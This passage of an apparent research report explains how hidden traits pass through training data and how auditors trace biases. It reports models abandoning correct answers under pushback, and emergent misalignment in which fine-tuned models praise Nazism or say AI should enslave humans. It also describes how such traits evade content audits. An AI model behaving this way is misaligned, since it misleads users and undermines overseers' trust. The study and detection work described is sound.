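In all these experiments, someone deliberately gave a teacher a trait. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (Blank, Ying and colleagues, 2026) found a related effect in Dolci, the preference data that Olmo 3's developer had made for ordinary use. The researchers asked the model 1,000 factual questions that it could answer correctly, then objected to its answers, for example by asking "Are you sure?" The 7-billion-weight model switched to a wrong answer 12% of the time after supervised fine-tuning and 32% of the time after preference optimisation.

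Much of the increase came from about half of the preference pairs, for which the developers had taken every preferred answer from a large model, Qwen3-32B, and every rejected answer from a small one, Qwen3-0.6B. This is an easy way to get pairs that differ in quality, but the large model also gave in to objections 22.5 times as often as the small one. Training on these pairs alone produced a rate of 35%. Swapping the labels, so that the small model's answers counted as better, reduced the rate to 0.6%.

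An auditor who read the preference pairs carefully would reasonably have expected training on them to reduce sycophancy. Only 11 of the roughly 260,000 pairs contained a user correcting a fact, and the model didn't abandon a correct answer in any of them. A language model classified 5.93% of preferred answers and 6.41% of rejected ones as agreeing with a stance the user had expressed. When just one answer in a pair endorsed a user's false belief, that answer was preferred only 10.6% of the time.

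The models that wrote the answers predicted the result much better. Blank and colleagues trained 15 students on answers from different pairs of teachers and compared each student's sycophancy with this quantity:

ln(sycophancy rate of the preferred model / sycophancy rate of the rejected model)

This measure is zero when the two teachers are equally sycophantic, and about 3.1 for the Qwen pair. It accounted for 76% of the variation among students. By contrast, removing the 60,000 pairs that an attribution method ranked as most responsible did not reduce sycophancy.

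*Subliminal Effects in Your Data* (Aden-Ali, Golowich and colleagues, 2026) explains how neutral examples can add up to a trait. Almost any example pushes a model very slightly towards or away from any given behaviour. Suppose each of 20,000 preference pairs shifts some tendency by 0.001 in one direction or the other. If the directions are random, the shifts mostly cancel and typically total about 0.14, but if they all point the same way, they total 20. No single pair looks unusual in either case. The paper showed that some subsets of ordinary preference data have such effects, including on models from other families, so it can matter who selected the examples as well as who wrote them.

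Blank and colleagues studied one behaviour in models with 7 or 8 billion weights, so their result may not carry over to larger models or to political stances. But their data came from a real training pipeline, so the case is more relevant to auditors than the owl example.

### Narrow training with broad effects

In emergent misalignment, an auditor can see the flaws in the training data but not how broadly they will affect the model. In *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026) describe an experiment they first reported in 2025. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 requests for help with code, each answered, without comment, with code that contained a security flaw. As expected, the model then wrote insecure code more than 80% of the time. It also gave misaligned answers to 20% of a set of unrelated questions, such as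 what it would do as ruler of the world. Some answers praised Nazi ideology or said that AI should enslave humans. The original GPT-4o gave no misaligned answers, while GPT-4.1 gave them about 50% of the time after the same kind of training.

Models showed no comparable change when trained on secure code, or on the same insecure code when the user had asked for it, for example to teach a class about security. A scanner that checked only the code would have given the same result for the insecure dataset whether or not users had asked for insecure code. Betley and colleagues suggest that the model learns from the intent that the answers imply. Giving insecure code to someone who hasn't asked for it suggests a malicious assistant, and the model then behaves like a malicious assistant in other contexts.

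Other teams have produced the effect at rates of up to 40% with bad medical advice, risky financial advice and encouragement to take up extreme sports. Betley and colleagues also found it in a base model with no safety training, so it doesn't depend on how a particular company trains its assistant.

The misalignment doesn't appear in every model. Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, found it consistently in GPT-4o but in only 2 of 12 open models, with larger models more susceptible. They report that it emerges late, after the model has nearly finished learning the task, and that developers can often avoid it by stopping training sooner. Betley and colleagues had doubted that stopping early would be enough, because in their tests the model was still improving at the task when the misalignment appeared. Either way, the same 6,000 examples can be harmful or fairly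 harmless depending on the model and the length of training, and an auditor can't determine either from the data.

What the model learned before fine-tuning probably explains part of the effect. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) traces the effect to a few directions in the model's internal activity that exist before fine-tuning. Blocking them during fine-tuning cut the rate of misaligned answers from 27.7% to zero, and adding them to an untouched model raised the rate to as much as 45.4%. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (2026), Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues used a model's internal activity before fine-tuning to partly predict how it would answer afterward. But *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (November 2026) still describes the cause as open, and other researchers point to the implied intent or to the training process itself.

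### Looking for a trait without knowing what it is

SALVE, a method from Hu and colleagues, is a promising way to search a dataset for hidden traits. It looks for the instruction that best predicts the data. If a teacher was instructed to love cats, then in theory no other instruction makes its number lists more probable on average. SALVE first trains a set of numbers that works well in place of a written instruction. It then asks the model to put those numbers into words, and keeps the sentences that predict the data best.

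SALVE named a teacher's favourite animal from the teacher's lists in 18 of 20 runs, while seven established methods that search for prompts in other ways never did. The average prediction error was 0.523 with no instruction, 0.437 with SALVE's instruction and 0.410 with the real one. SALVE also worked on preference data the researchers selected to encourage sycophancy or misalignment, and usually returned bland instructions for randomly selected pairs.

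Hu and colleagues tested only datasets built to have a hidden effect. If a dataset has several effects, a single instruction may capture only the strongest. Some recovered instructions included invented details, such as a remark about carbohydrates in an instruction about flattery. SALVE also found traits in datasets that had failed to change the student, so a positive result doesn't prove that a model trained on the data will acquire the trait.

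Egan, Gilligan-Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Defence against the dark arts of distillation*, look at changes in weights instead. They train copies of one base model on several datasets from the same teacher, each for a different task, and look for a change that all the copies share. They score each direction in the weights by, roughly, dividing the average change across the copies by its variance. Suppose three datasets move the weights by 0.9, 1.0 and 1.1 in one direction and by 1, 5 and 9 in another. The second change is larger on average, but the first scores 150 and the second about 0.5. The first is the better candidate for a trait, since a trait should stay much the same across tasks while skills vary.

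In tests, the method recovered animal preferences without anyone specifying what to look for, and removing the shared direction suppressed them with almost no loss of ability. But the method always returns some direction, so an auditor has to exaggerate that direction in a model and see whether behaviour changes. The method also assumes that the trait transfers evenly and that the tasks don't require it.

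Deleting a suspicious word is less reliable. Madl excluded a company's or brand's name from everything the student learned to predict, but related words still carried the preference. The student's average probability of producing the name rose to 0.40, about 2,500 times its earlier level. When Madl transferred sycophancy in a similar way, four kinds of audit failed to detect it. Madl concludes that the remaining option for traits like this is to control which teachers and training procedures a developer uses.

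### Recording which model produced the data

The Nature paper on subliminal learning recommends that safety evaluations examine "the origins of models and training data" as well as behaviour. An auditor would need to know which model wrote each text, which base model it came from, what instructions it had, and how the developer filtered its output. For preference data, she would need this for both answers in a pair. Blank and colleagues could explain Olmo 3's sycophancy because its developers had documented the models they used. They couldn't do the same calculation for Tülu 3, an earlier model family from the same institute, because the answers in its preference data aren't labelled with the model that wrote them.

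Careful developers need such records too. Oskar Hollinsworth of the non-profit FAR.AI, who reviewed the paper for Nature, told Live Science that he thinks accidents are more likely than misuse at the largest AI companies.

Recording the teacher model's name isn't enough, because someone still has to test that teacher for the right trait, and even the test result may be a poor guide to what the teacher passes on. Tang and colleagues gave teachers a liking for bears by training them on documents that expressed it. The teachers became about equally fond of bears whether those statements came at the start or the end of each document, but their students acquired substantially less of the liking when the statements came at the start. An auditor may therefore have to examine the teacher's training data as well as the student's.

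### What a content audit can still claim

An auditor who has read a random sample of a dataset can report what the dataset contains and how sure she is. If she finds no text advocating a policy in 3,000 random documents, she can say with 95% confidence that such texts make up less than about 0.1% of the dataset. She can also warn about visible leanings, because a strong lean in fine-tuning data, like those in WildChat and Alpaca, is a good reason to expect one in the model.

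An auditor can catch some of the data that cause emergent misalignment by looking for insecure code and bad advice as well as political opinions. In one follow-up that Betley and colleagues cite, the effect appeared only when insecure examples made up at least 75% of the fine-tuning data. Flaws that common would be hard to miss in a sample if someone on the team could recognise them.

An auditor can't certify that a model trained on the data will lack a trait just because the texts don't express it. Dolci's preferred answers were no more agreeable than its rejected ones, yet training on them made the model more sycophantic. To find this out, an auditor would have had to know which models wrote the answers, or train a model on them and test it.

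## Tracing a bias back to training examples

An auditor who finds that a model favours one side of a question will usually want to know which training examples caused the bias. The ideal test is to remove some examples, retrain the model from scratch and measure how much its behaviour changes. Retraining a large language model more than a few times is too expensive, so researchers have developed methods to estimate the result, known as training data attribution.

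### Removing examples and retraining

The word-score program trains in a moment, so anyone can run the ideal test on it. In dataset A, "tradition" occurs once in each of 30 approved texts and 9 rejected ones, which gives it a score of ln(31/10), or 1.13. Removing texts and running the program again has these effects:

| Texts removed | New score | Change |
|---|---|---|
| One approved text | ln(30/10) = 1.10 | −0.03 |
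| One rejected text | ln(31/9) = 1.24 | +0.11 |
| 20 approved texts from one magazine | ln(11/10) = 0.10 | −1.04 |

Dropping any one of the 30 approved texts lowers the score by only 3%, so an auditor who tested them one at a time would conclude that none was responsible for the preference. But if 20 of them came from the same magazine, dropping the magazine would lower the score by more than 90%. A bias can therefore be large even though no single document matters much, and whether an auditor finds its source depends on whether she tests texts, authors or publications.

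She also can't work out the magazine's effect by adding up the effects of its texts. Twenty times 0.033 is 0.66, well short of the actual fall of 1.04, because each remaining text matters more once others are removed. Matlin, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026) give the same warning about language models in *Data Attribution Should Steer Pretraining*.

*OLMoTrace* (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025) counts 3.2 billion documents in the training data of OLMo 2 32B, a predecessor of Olmo 3. Testing each document separately would take several times that many training runs. Two runs on identical data produce slightly different models, so the auditor would need several runs per document to tell its effect from chance.

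### Influence functions

An influence function estimates the effect of removing an example without any retraining. Statisticians developed the idea in the 1970s, and Pang Wei Koh and Percy Liang adapted it to deep learning in 2017. The formula is:

Influence of z on φ = −∇φ(θ)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z, θ)

- z is one training example, and θ stands for all the model's weights after training.
- φ is a number that measures the behaviour, such as the log probability the model gives to an answer that supports a policy. Its gradient, ∇φ(θ), lists how fast φ would rise as each weight rose.
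- L(z, θ) is the model's loss on the example. Its gradient, ∇L(z, θ), lists how fast that loss would rise as each weight rose. Training on z pushes the weights the opposite way.
- H, the Hessian, is a table describing how the average training loss curves as the weights change. Its inverse, H⁻¹, converts a push on the weights into the distance they would move.
- ᵀ means that the two lists on either side are multiplied entry by entry and the results added up.

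The formula assumes that the model has finished training, so the pushes on the weights from all its examples cancel out. Counting z slightly more, by an amount ε, adds a push of −ε∇L(z, θ). The weights then move by −εH⁻¹∇L(z, θ), at which point the pushes cancel out again. Multiplying this move by ∇φ(θ) gives the change in behaviour. Removing one of n examples is the same as setting ε to −1/n, so it changes φ by about −1/n times the influence.

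Suppose a model has only one weight. Raising the weight increases φ at a rate of 2 and reduces the loss on z at a rate of 3, and H is 6. The influence of z is then −2 × (1/6) × (−3) = 1, and removing z from a dataset of 1,000 examples would lower φ by about 0.001. If H were 60, because moving the weight raised the loss on the rest of the data more steeply, the effect would be a tenth as large.

The formula is a linear approximation around the current model, so it works best for small changes. Applied to the word-score program, the same approach predicts that each approved text contributes 1/31, or 0.032, compared with the true value of 0.033. For the magazine with 20 texts, it predicts a fall of 0.65, but the true fall is 1.04.

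The reasoning assumes that training has reached a true minimum, where the loss curves upwards in every direction. *Under the Influence* (Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues, 2026) points out that developers rarely train neural networks that far, and that the loss is often flat or curves downwards in some directions. The Hessian is also enormous. For a model with 7 billion weights it has 49 quintillion entries, so researchers use approximations such as EK-FAC, which handles the layers separately and breaks each layer's part of the Hessian into smaller factors.

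### Gender bias in word embeddings

An early study succeeded in tracing a social bias to documents and confirming the result by retraining. It concerned word embeddings, which represent each word as a list of numbers so that words used in similar contexts get similar lists. Brunet, Alkalay-Houlihan and colleagues (2018), in *Understanding the Origins of Bias in Word Embeddings*, trained embeddings on 20 years of New York Times articles. They then used an established test of whether science words were closer to male words, such as "he" and "brother", and arts words closer to female ones:

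Bias = (average lean of science words − average lean of arts words) / standard deviation of the leans

A word's lean is its average similarity to the male words minus its average similarity to the female words. An unbiased embedding scores zero by this standard, and the New York Times embedding scored 1.14.

The researchers used influence functions to estimate how much each article contributed to the bias. Their embedding algorithm, GloVe, learns from a table of how often words occur near one another, so removing an article means subtracting its counts from the table. With one simplifying assumption, the Hessian splits into a small block for each word. They then had to recalculate only the vectors of the few test words whose counts the article affected, which made it practical to score every article in the corpus.

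They checked these estimates by removing articles and training new embeddings. Removing a typical article had too little effect to detect among the random differences between training runs, so they removed sets of 10 to 10,000 articles and trained several embeddings for each set. The predicted and actual changes matched closely, with an r² of at least 0.985 in every configuration. Removing a set that the method had picked out changed the bias significantly in 38 of 40 cases, compared with 2 of 36 for random sets. When removing a set reversed the bias, the estimates were too small, much like the straight-line estimate for the magazine, but they still ranked the sets correctly.

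It was easy to see why most of the influential articles affected the bias. Those that increased it included obituaries of male scientists and a report headlined "60 New Members Elected to Academy of Sciences", in which nearly all the new members were men. An article about the pay and recognition of women in astronomy reduced it. Some of the most influential articles contained none of the test's science or arts words, only synonyms, so an auditor searching for those words would have missed them.

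Removing 1,000 articles, about 0.07% of the corpus, reversed the measured bias. The test uses short lists of words, some of them rare, and a few articles can easily shift the embedding of a rare word, so the reversal doesn't mean that the newspaper's association of men with science rested on 1,000 articles. Brunet and colleagues found that many of the influential articles contained "hers" or dealt with astronomy, and they describe this as a weakness of the test. But removing influential articles also reduced the bias in embeddings made with word2vec instead of GloVe. Their score fell from 1.35 to 0.11 when the researchers removed the 10,000 articles that contributed most to the bias, less than 1% of the corpus.

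### From one answer to a concept

To apply influence functions to a chatbot, an auditor has to decide what φ measures, usually the model's loss on a particular answer. But an answer that expresses a value also has a topic, a format and a vocabulary, and the training examples that made those more likely will rank highly too.

In *Concept Influence*, Kowal, Paulo and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a model, Qwen2.5-7B, on a dataset containing extreme opinions, then asked it how to take revenge on someone. The model recommended a black-market weapon and also mentioned identity verification, privacy and free-speech laws. Standard influence functions traced the answer to groups of training examples about legal terms, tax relief and food.

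Their alternative replaces the answer with a direction in the model's internal activity that corresponds to a concept, in this case "evil". If a is the list of numbers describing the activity at one layer, and v is the list describing the direction, the strength of the concept is v · a, the sum of the products of matching entries. This strength replaces φ in the formula, which otherwise stays the same. For the revenge question, the new method identified examples about slavery, conspiracy theories and crime.

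An auditor can also get better results from standard influence functions by choosing φ carefully. *Understanding Impact of Human Feedback via Influence Functions* (2025) describes a search for ratings that rewarded length or sycophancy. The search worked better when the researchers measured influence on a selected set of concise or less sycophantic answers instead of their full set of test answers.

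Kowal and colleagues tested their rankings by retraining. They used four datasets that can cause emergent misalignment, in which training on narrow data makes a model misbehave more widely. The datasets covered extreme opinions, bad medical advice, insecure code and incorrect solutions to maths problems, each mixed with an equal number of sound examples. They fine-tuned a model on each mixture, ranked the examples, removed the top-ranked ones and fine-tuned again. Another model rated how evil the answers were on a scale from 0 to 100.

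Removing the top-ranked examples substantially lowered the score on every dataset, and Concept Influence worked better than standard influence functions. Training on only the top-ranked examples raised the score. The full insecure-code dataset produced an evil score of about 1, while a small subset chosen by influence produced a score roughly ten times higher. Labelling each piece of code secure or insecure would not have identified this subset, because some insecure examples did far more harm than others.

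The method costs as much as standard influence functions, but the researchers also tested two cheap approximations. Vector Filter just measures how strongly the concept appears in the model's activity when it reads a training example. Projection Difference subtracts the strength of the concept in the model's own answer to the same prompt, since an example that matches what the model already does won't teach it much. The times for 1,000 examples were:

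| Method | Seconds |
|---|---|
| Concept Influence | 1,170 |
| Standard influence functions | 1,161 |
| Projection Difference | 142 |
| Vector Filter | 57 |

The figures for the two slower methods don't include approximating the inverse Hessian. At these speeds, scoring the 3.2 billion documents used to train OLMo 2 32B would take about 117 years with Concept Influence and nearly 6 years with Vector Filter. Developers could divide the work among many machines, but these methods are much more practical for fine-tuning data than for pretraining data.

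Vector Filter did best in a test on OpenAssistant, a real collection of conversations written by volunteers. Fine-tuning a base model on all the English conversations raised its score for following instructions from 38 to 67, but also raised its evil score from about 0.5 to 2.3. Fine-tuning on only the 5% that Vector Filter ranked safest gave the same instruction-following score, with an evil score of 0.8. On the maths dataset, however, Vector Filter sometimes failed completely, presumably because wrong answers to maths problems don't look evil. An auditor worried about traits that don't show in the text therefore has reason to use the slower methods.

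Attribution can also fail altogether, as it did when Blank and colleagues used it to look for the preference pairs behind Olmo 3's sycophancy.

### Matching a model's words to its training data

The Allen Institute's OLMoTrace takes the simpler approach of looking for passages in a model's answer that also appear word for word in its training data. It is fast enough to search all 4.6 trillion tokens of that data while the user waits.

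The system uses a prebuilt index that lists every position in the training data, sorted alphabetically by the text that follows it. To find the longest match starting at a given word of the answer, the system looks up where the answer from that word onward would fall in this order. Because alphabetical order groups texts that begin the same way, the longest match must be right next to that place.

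The program then multiplies the frequencies of the tokens in each match and keeps the matches with the lowest products. These matches tend to be long or contain unusual words. The program retrieves up to 10 documents for each match and ranks them by how many important words they share with the whole conversation. The search takes about 4.5 seconds for an average answer. In Liu and colleagues' final evaluation, a language model gave the top document an average relevance score of 1.82 out of 3.

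A match proves that the training data contain those words, and it often leads to the web page they came from. This helps an auditor who suspects that a model is repeating a slogan. But Liu and colleagues warn against treating the matching documents as the cause of the answer. If a model writes that "secure borders are a basic duty of government", the matching documents might include a politician's speech and an article attacking it. The model might also have written the same sentence if neither had been in its training data.

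OLMoTrace's display can mislead because it merges overlapping matches into one highlighted passage. *LLMs Can Leak Training Data But Do They Want To?* (2026) notes that the merged passage may not occur as a whole anywhere in the corpus.

The absence of a match proves even less, because a model can repeat an idea in different words. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) tested OLMoTrace on code with renamed variables. In longer snippets, the new names broke the text into short fragments that many documents shared, and the true source no longer ranked first. Paraphrasing a political argument would probably have a similar effect.

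*One Model, Many Morals* (2025) applied OLMoTrace to moral judgements by OLMo 2 32B. Of the tokens that matched the training data, 86% were in the model's reasoning, 12% in its explanation and only about 1% in its decision. Some of this gap is inevitable because a decision is much shorter than the reasoning behind it, but an auditor interested in which side the model takes would still find few matches for the decision.

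### When the source is spread over many documents

Values are likely to be harder to trace than slogans, because many documents can teach the same bias. *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) measured how much this matters by fine-tuning a model on documents about made-up functions, such as one that always returns the same value. Yu, Wang and colleagues therefore knew exactly which documents had taught the model each fact. For a fact taught by N documents, they counted how many of those documents were among the N that an attribution method ranked highest.

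A method called TRAK found the right document about 90% of the time when there was one document per fact, but found less than 10% of the right documents when there were 50 per fact. The success rate of EK-FAC influence functions fell from 70% to 45%. A plain keyword search did well throughout because each function had a unique name. Keyword search is unlikely to help as much with a political leaning, which has no such name.

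Yu and colleagues found that the evidence was usually in a few tokens of each document, and that averaging over the whole document drowned it out. The usual loss makes this worse. If p is the probability that the model gives to the correct token, then:

Gradient of the usual loss = (1 − p) × gradient of the negative log-odds

The negative log-odds, −log(p / (1 − p)), is another way to score the same prediction. When the model has learned a fact so well that p is 0.99, the usual gradient is only 1% as large as the gradient of the log-odds, so the token that states the fact contributes almost nothing to the calculation. Using the log-odds and counting only the highest-scoring tokens in each document improved the results by 35 to 72 percentage points.

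An experiment on toxic language also shows that it matters whether influence is attributed to documents or to tokens. Matlin and colleagues describe how Coalson and colleagues (2025) traced toxicity in Pythia-160M, a small model they had trained on a billion tokens of web text. Dropping the most influential 10% of documents reduced toxicity by at most 10%. Dropping half the documents reduced it by 33% but made the model noticeably worse at predicting ordinary text. The researchers then kept the documents and penalised clusters of influential tokens during pretraining, about 2% of all tokens. Toxicity fell to between a quarter and a tenth of its former level, with little loss of fluency.

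Moral and political leanings may be more like writing style than like facts, since they can run through a whole text, as style does. Berdoz, Lanzendörfer and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution in Large Language Models via Bidirectional Gradient Optimization*, conclude that stylistic influence usually comes from many passages. They trained a small model on books from Project Gutenberg and had it continue sentences by various authors. To find the sources of a continuation, they adjusted the model slightly to make that continuation more or less likely, then looked for the training passages whose loss changed most. Retraining without the top 20, 50 or 100 passages made the continuation less likely, and had a larger effect than leaving out passages chosen by three other methods. Retraining takes so much compute that they ran this check on only four continuations, even though the corpus had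 just 2 million tokens.

### Errors and disagreements

Sindlinger and colleagues tested whether highly ranked examples contain what an auditor is looking for. They trained small models with and without sentences containing a particular grammatical construction. The removed sentences were probably responsible for the cases that only the full model got right, so they used those cases to check whether influence functions could find the sentences. With the largest model, the best method's ten highest-ranked examples contained the right grammar 86% of the time for one construction but only 30% for another. For facts, the figure was at most 35%.

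Many of the other examples were still relevant. A sentence such as "the boy hurt his knee" could help a model learn to write "the boy hurt himself". But most of the sentences ranked highest for Wikipedia facts mentioned only one of the two things the fact connects, such as Paris but not France. The researchers warn that misidentified data could lead to "unwarranted blame". An auditor would run this risk by accusing a publisher of biasing a model because the publisher's articles ranked highly.

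Errors also arise because the formulas don't match how developers train models. *How Faithful Is Trajectory-Based Data Attribution?* (Deng, Hu and colleagues, 2026) examined methods that follow a training run step by step and estimate what would have happened if one step had left out an example. It compared these estimates with the results of repeating the run without the example. The standard formula assumes a simple training procedure called SGD, but most developers use AdamW, which keeps a running record of earlier gradients and adjusts each weight at its own rate. For Llama 3.2-1B, the rank correlation between estimates and results was 0.16 to 0.33 with the standard formula and 0.28 to 0.67 with one designed for AdamW. The estimates got worse at higher learning rates and when more training followed the step, which suggests that the effects of early pretraining would be especially hard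 to trace.

Different methods can also point to different examples. *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods* (Schoenegger and Roth, 2026) compared 12 methods on 35 fine-tuned models. The methods fell into four families, based on gradients, the model's internal activity, separate embedding models and shared words. The study tested how well one method's scores predicted which of two training examples another method would rank higher. When the two methods came from different families, the predictions were rarely more than 65% accurate, compared with 50% for guessing. The rankings from gradients and embeddings were almost unrelated.

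Schoenegger and Roth worry that someone acting in bad faith could pick whichever method supports their claim. A developer accused of bias might choose a method that traces it to a public web crawl, while a critic might choose one that traces it to the developer's own fine-tuning data. An auditor can guard against this by choosing her methods before seeing any results and reporting the results of every method. If the methods disagree, she can settle which is right only by removing the suspect examples and retraining the model.

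### What outsiders can do

With a fully open model such as Olmo 3, an outsider can use any of these methods if she can pay for the computing. For a closed model, she needs substitutes. In *Exploring Training Data Attribution under Limited Access Constraints*, Zhang, Deng and colleagues (2025) studied outsiders who have a model's training data but not its weights, and who can train a proxy, usually a smaller model, on the same data and run the attribution on that. This worked fairly well when the proxy had the same general design as the target, even if its size was different. It failed when the design was different, even when the researchers trained the proxy to imitate the target's answers. Untrained models also gave somewhat useful scores, so an outsider on a small budget could use them for a rough first search.

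These substitutes still require the training data, which most developers keep private. An auditor who has only a model's weights can estimate how training on texts she supplies would change the model, but she can't tell whether the developer used those texts. She can use membership inference to guess whether the model trained on a particular text, but this doesn't measure how the text affected the model's behaviour. A developer could run OLMoTrace or an influence method on its private data at her request, but she would have to trust the developer to search all of the data.

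### Political bias in large language models

No published study appears to have traced a political or social bias in a large language model to particular documents and then confirmed the result by retraining without them. Ceron and colleagues compared stances in datasets and models but didn't remove any documents. *Better Aligned with Survey Respondents or Training Data?* (2025) compares models' leanings on US Supreme Court cases with the documents in their pretraining data and with public opinion, also without removing any documents.

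Kowal and colleagues came closer. Their opinions dataset includes political questions, such as whether Germany has too much influence in the European Union, and they retrained without the examples they had identified. However, they scored the resulting models for evil and sycophancy, not political lean, and the extreme answers had been put in the dataset deliberately. Tice and colleagues retrained models after removing most discussion of AI from the training data, but they chose that category in advance rather than looking for particular documents.

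Such a study looks feasible for a small fine-tuning dataset such as Alpaca, which made one of Bhatia and colleagues' models more supportive of immigration. A researcher could rank the examples by their influence on that stance, remove the top few hundred, and fine-tune the model several times on the rest. She would then compare the results with those from removing the same number of random examples. For pretraining, she would probably have to remove whole sources, such as all the articles from one group of news sites, and use a small model to keep the cost down.

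If the model's support for immigration fell, she would know the examples had contributed to that support, but not necessarily why. As Matlin and colleagues point out, a successful change to the data doesn't prove the reason for making it was correct. The examples she removed might argue for immigration, or they might just share an agreeable tone that makes the model more likely to support whatever policy it is asked about. To find out, she could remove only the agreeable examples that have nothing to do with immigration and retrain the model.

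## Measuring a finished model's values from its answers

An auditor who has neither the training data nor the weights can give the model a questionnaire, make it choose between two outcomes, have a judge classify its free writing, or send it matching requests from opposite political sides. These methods are cheap and work on any chatbot, but their results often conflict, and researchers disagree about whether the answers reflect stable values.

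### Questionnaires

The Political Compass Test, a free online questionnaire, is a popular way to measure a model's political values. Respondents rate 62 propositions, such as "the freer the market, the freer the people", on a four-point scale from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree", with no neutral option. It places each respondent on an economic scale from left to right and a social scale from libertarian to authoritarian.

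The test's authors don't publish their scoring rules, so Löhr, Yuan and Färber (2025), in *The Hidden Bias*, had people and language models label the direction of each proposition. They then scored eight models on each scale with this formula:

Bias = (R − L) / 2

For the economic scale, R is the share of right-leaning propositions that the model agrees with minus the share it disagrees with, and L is the same figure for left-leaning propositions. The score is (R − L)/2, which runs from −1 for the left to 1 for the right. If a model agrees with 3 of 12 right-leaning propositions and 10 of 12 left-leaning ones, R is −0.5, L is 0.67 and the score is −0.58. A model that agrees with everything scores 0, because R and L are both 1.

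All eight models leaned left and libertarian, with economic scores between −0.57 and −0.92. Neutral here means agreeing equally with the left-leaning and right-leaning propositions on this list. If the right-leaning ones were more extreme, a model with moderate answers would score as left-leaning. The language of the test also affected the scores. GPT-4.1 mini scored −0.83 in English and 0.49 further to the right in Czech.

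Röttger, Hofmann and colleagues (2024), in *Political Compass or Spinning Arrow?*, found that 10 of 12 earlier studies using the Political Compass Test had instructed models to pick one of its four answers. Without that instruction, four of the ten models they tested never picked one, and no model did so more than about three-quarters of the time. In a sample of 100 responses that didn't pick an answer, 95% stressed that the model couldn't express an opinion and 63% gave arguments for both sides. The test cannot score such responses, though many people would consider them the ideal way to answer a political question.

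Small changes in wording also had large effects. When the researchers asked GPT-3.5 to "state" its opinion of the propositions instead of asking how it "perceives" them, its economic score moved from −1.5 to −3.2 and its social score from −1.9 to −4.4. That shift is larger than the gap between Joe Biden and Donald Trump on the same test in 2020. The direction of the lean was much more reliable than its size, since GPT-3.5 and Mistral 7B, the two models tested, stayed in the left-libertarian quadrant under all ten wordings.

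The researchers next had the two models write blog posts, opinion pieces and similar texts that took a clear stance on each proposition. GPT-3.5 switched from mostly agreeing to mostly disagreeing on 19 of the 62 propositions, and Mistral 7B on 23. On economic questions, about two-thirds of the changes were to the right. Neither model switched from disagreeing to agreeing on any proposition, so part of the explanation may be that the models tend to agree with statements in a multiple-choice format, whatever their politics. Ceron and colleagues guarded against this by including a reversed version of every statement.

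Röttger and colleagues recommend limiting claims to the setting tested. For example, an auditor could report that the blog posts a model writes usually oppose a policy, but not that the model opposes it in general.

### Forced choices between outcomes

In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) argue that models have more consistent values than this suggests. They gave 23 models pairs of outcomes from a list of 500, such as receiving a kayak or the United States adopting a carbon tax. Each model had to choose the outcome it preferred by answering only "A" or "B". The researchers asked every question in both orders, usually ten times each.

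They then looked for a utility function, which gives each outcome a number for how strongly the model favours it. In their version, the utility of outcome x varies around a mean μ(x) with variance σ²(x), and the probability of choosing x over y is:

P(x over y) = Φ((μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ²(x) + σ²(y)))

Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which converts 0 into 50% and 1 into 84%. If x has a mean of 2, y has a mean of 1 and both have a variance of 0.5, the model should choose x 84% of the time.

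No utility function fits a model's preferences well if they run in circles, for example if the model prefers a kayak to a horse, a horse to a parrot and a parrot to a kayak. In the largest models, fewer than 1% of sampled triples of options formed a circle. When these models said in their own words which painting they would save from a fire, or answered similar questions, they named the option with the highest utility more than 60% of the time.

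The best-known result concerns human lives. For each country, the researchers fitted a curve to the utility of saving N people:

U(N) = a × ln(N) + b

N American lives are worth one Japanese life when a(US) × ln(N) + b(US) = b(Japan), since ln(1) is 0. If a(US) is 1 and b(Japan) is 2.3 higher than b(US), N is about 10. For GPT-4o, the researchers found a rate of roughly 10 American lives to one Japanese life, whereas a neutral rate is one to one.

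These rates can make a modest difference look dramatic because N grows exponentially with the gap in utility. In the example, halving the gap would reduce the rate from 10 to about 3, and doubling it would raise the rate to about 100.

### How reordering the options reverses a preference

Mazeika and colleagues asked every question in both orders for good reason. They describe what happened when GPT-4o chose between a car and a sum of money:

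| Sum offered | Answer with money as option A | Answer with the car as option A |
|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | B (car) | A (car) |
| $3,000 | A (money) | A (car) |
| $10,000 | A (money) | B (money) |

An auditor who offered GPT-4o a choice between $3,000 and a car would have concluded that it preferred the money if she always listed the money first, and the car if she always listed the car first. Averaging the results from the two orders gives 50% for each option, which Mazeika and colleagues interpret as indifference. They have good reason to, because GPT-4o chose consistently when the sum was higher or lower, and averaging the orders made the fitted utilities better at predicting other choices.

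When Claude 3.5 Sonnet had no clear preference, it usually answered "B". This could distort a political test. Suppose an auditor asks GPT-4o and Claude to choose between policies in 100 pairs, and always labels the left-wing one "A". Both models prefer the left-wing policy in 30 pairs and the right-wing one in 30, and are indifferent in the other 40. If GPT-4o answers "A" to those 40 and Claude answers "B", GPT-4o will seem to favour the left-wing policy in 70 pairs and Claude will seem to favour the right-wing one in 70, although their preferences are identical.

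### What happens when models can answer "no preference"

Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Randomness, Not Representation*, tested whether such results depend on the format of the question. They gave five leading models 180 questions from international opinion surveys and reversed the order of the answer options, or asked for an option's number instead of its text. The standard deviation between the 15 countries in the surveys was 0.114 on a scale from 0 to 1, and the format changes often had a larger effect.

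A less direct test gave similar results. The models rated pairs of job application letters that expressed opposite cultural values, such as individualism and collectivism. When a model had to explain its reasoning before giving a rating, its apparent preference changed significantly on three of six cultural dimensions.

Khan and colleagues then had GPT-4o compare the value of lives in 11 countries, taking every pair in both directions, on two scales. The first scale had four possible answers, each favouring one country in the pair, and GPT-4o valued lives unequally, as Mazeika and colleagues had found. The second scale added "No preference" as a fifth answer, and GPT-4o chose it for 100% of the pairs.

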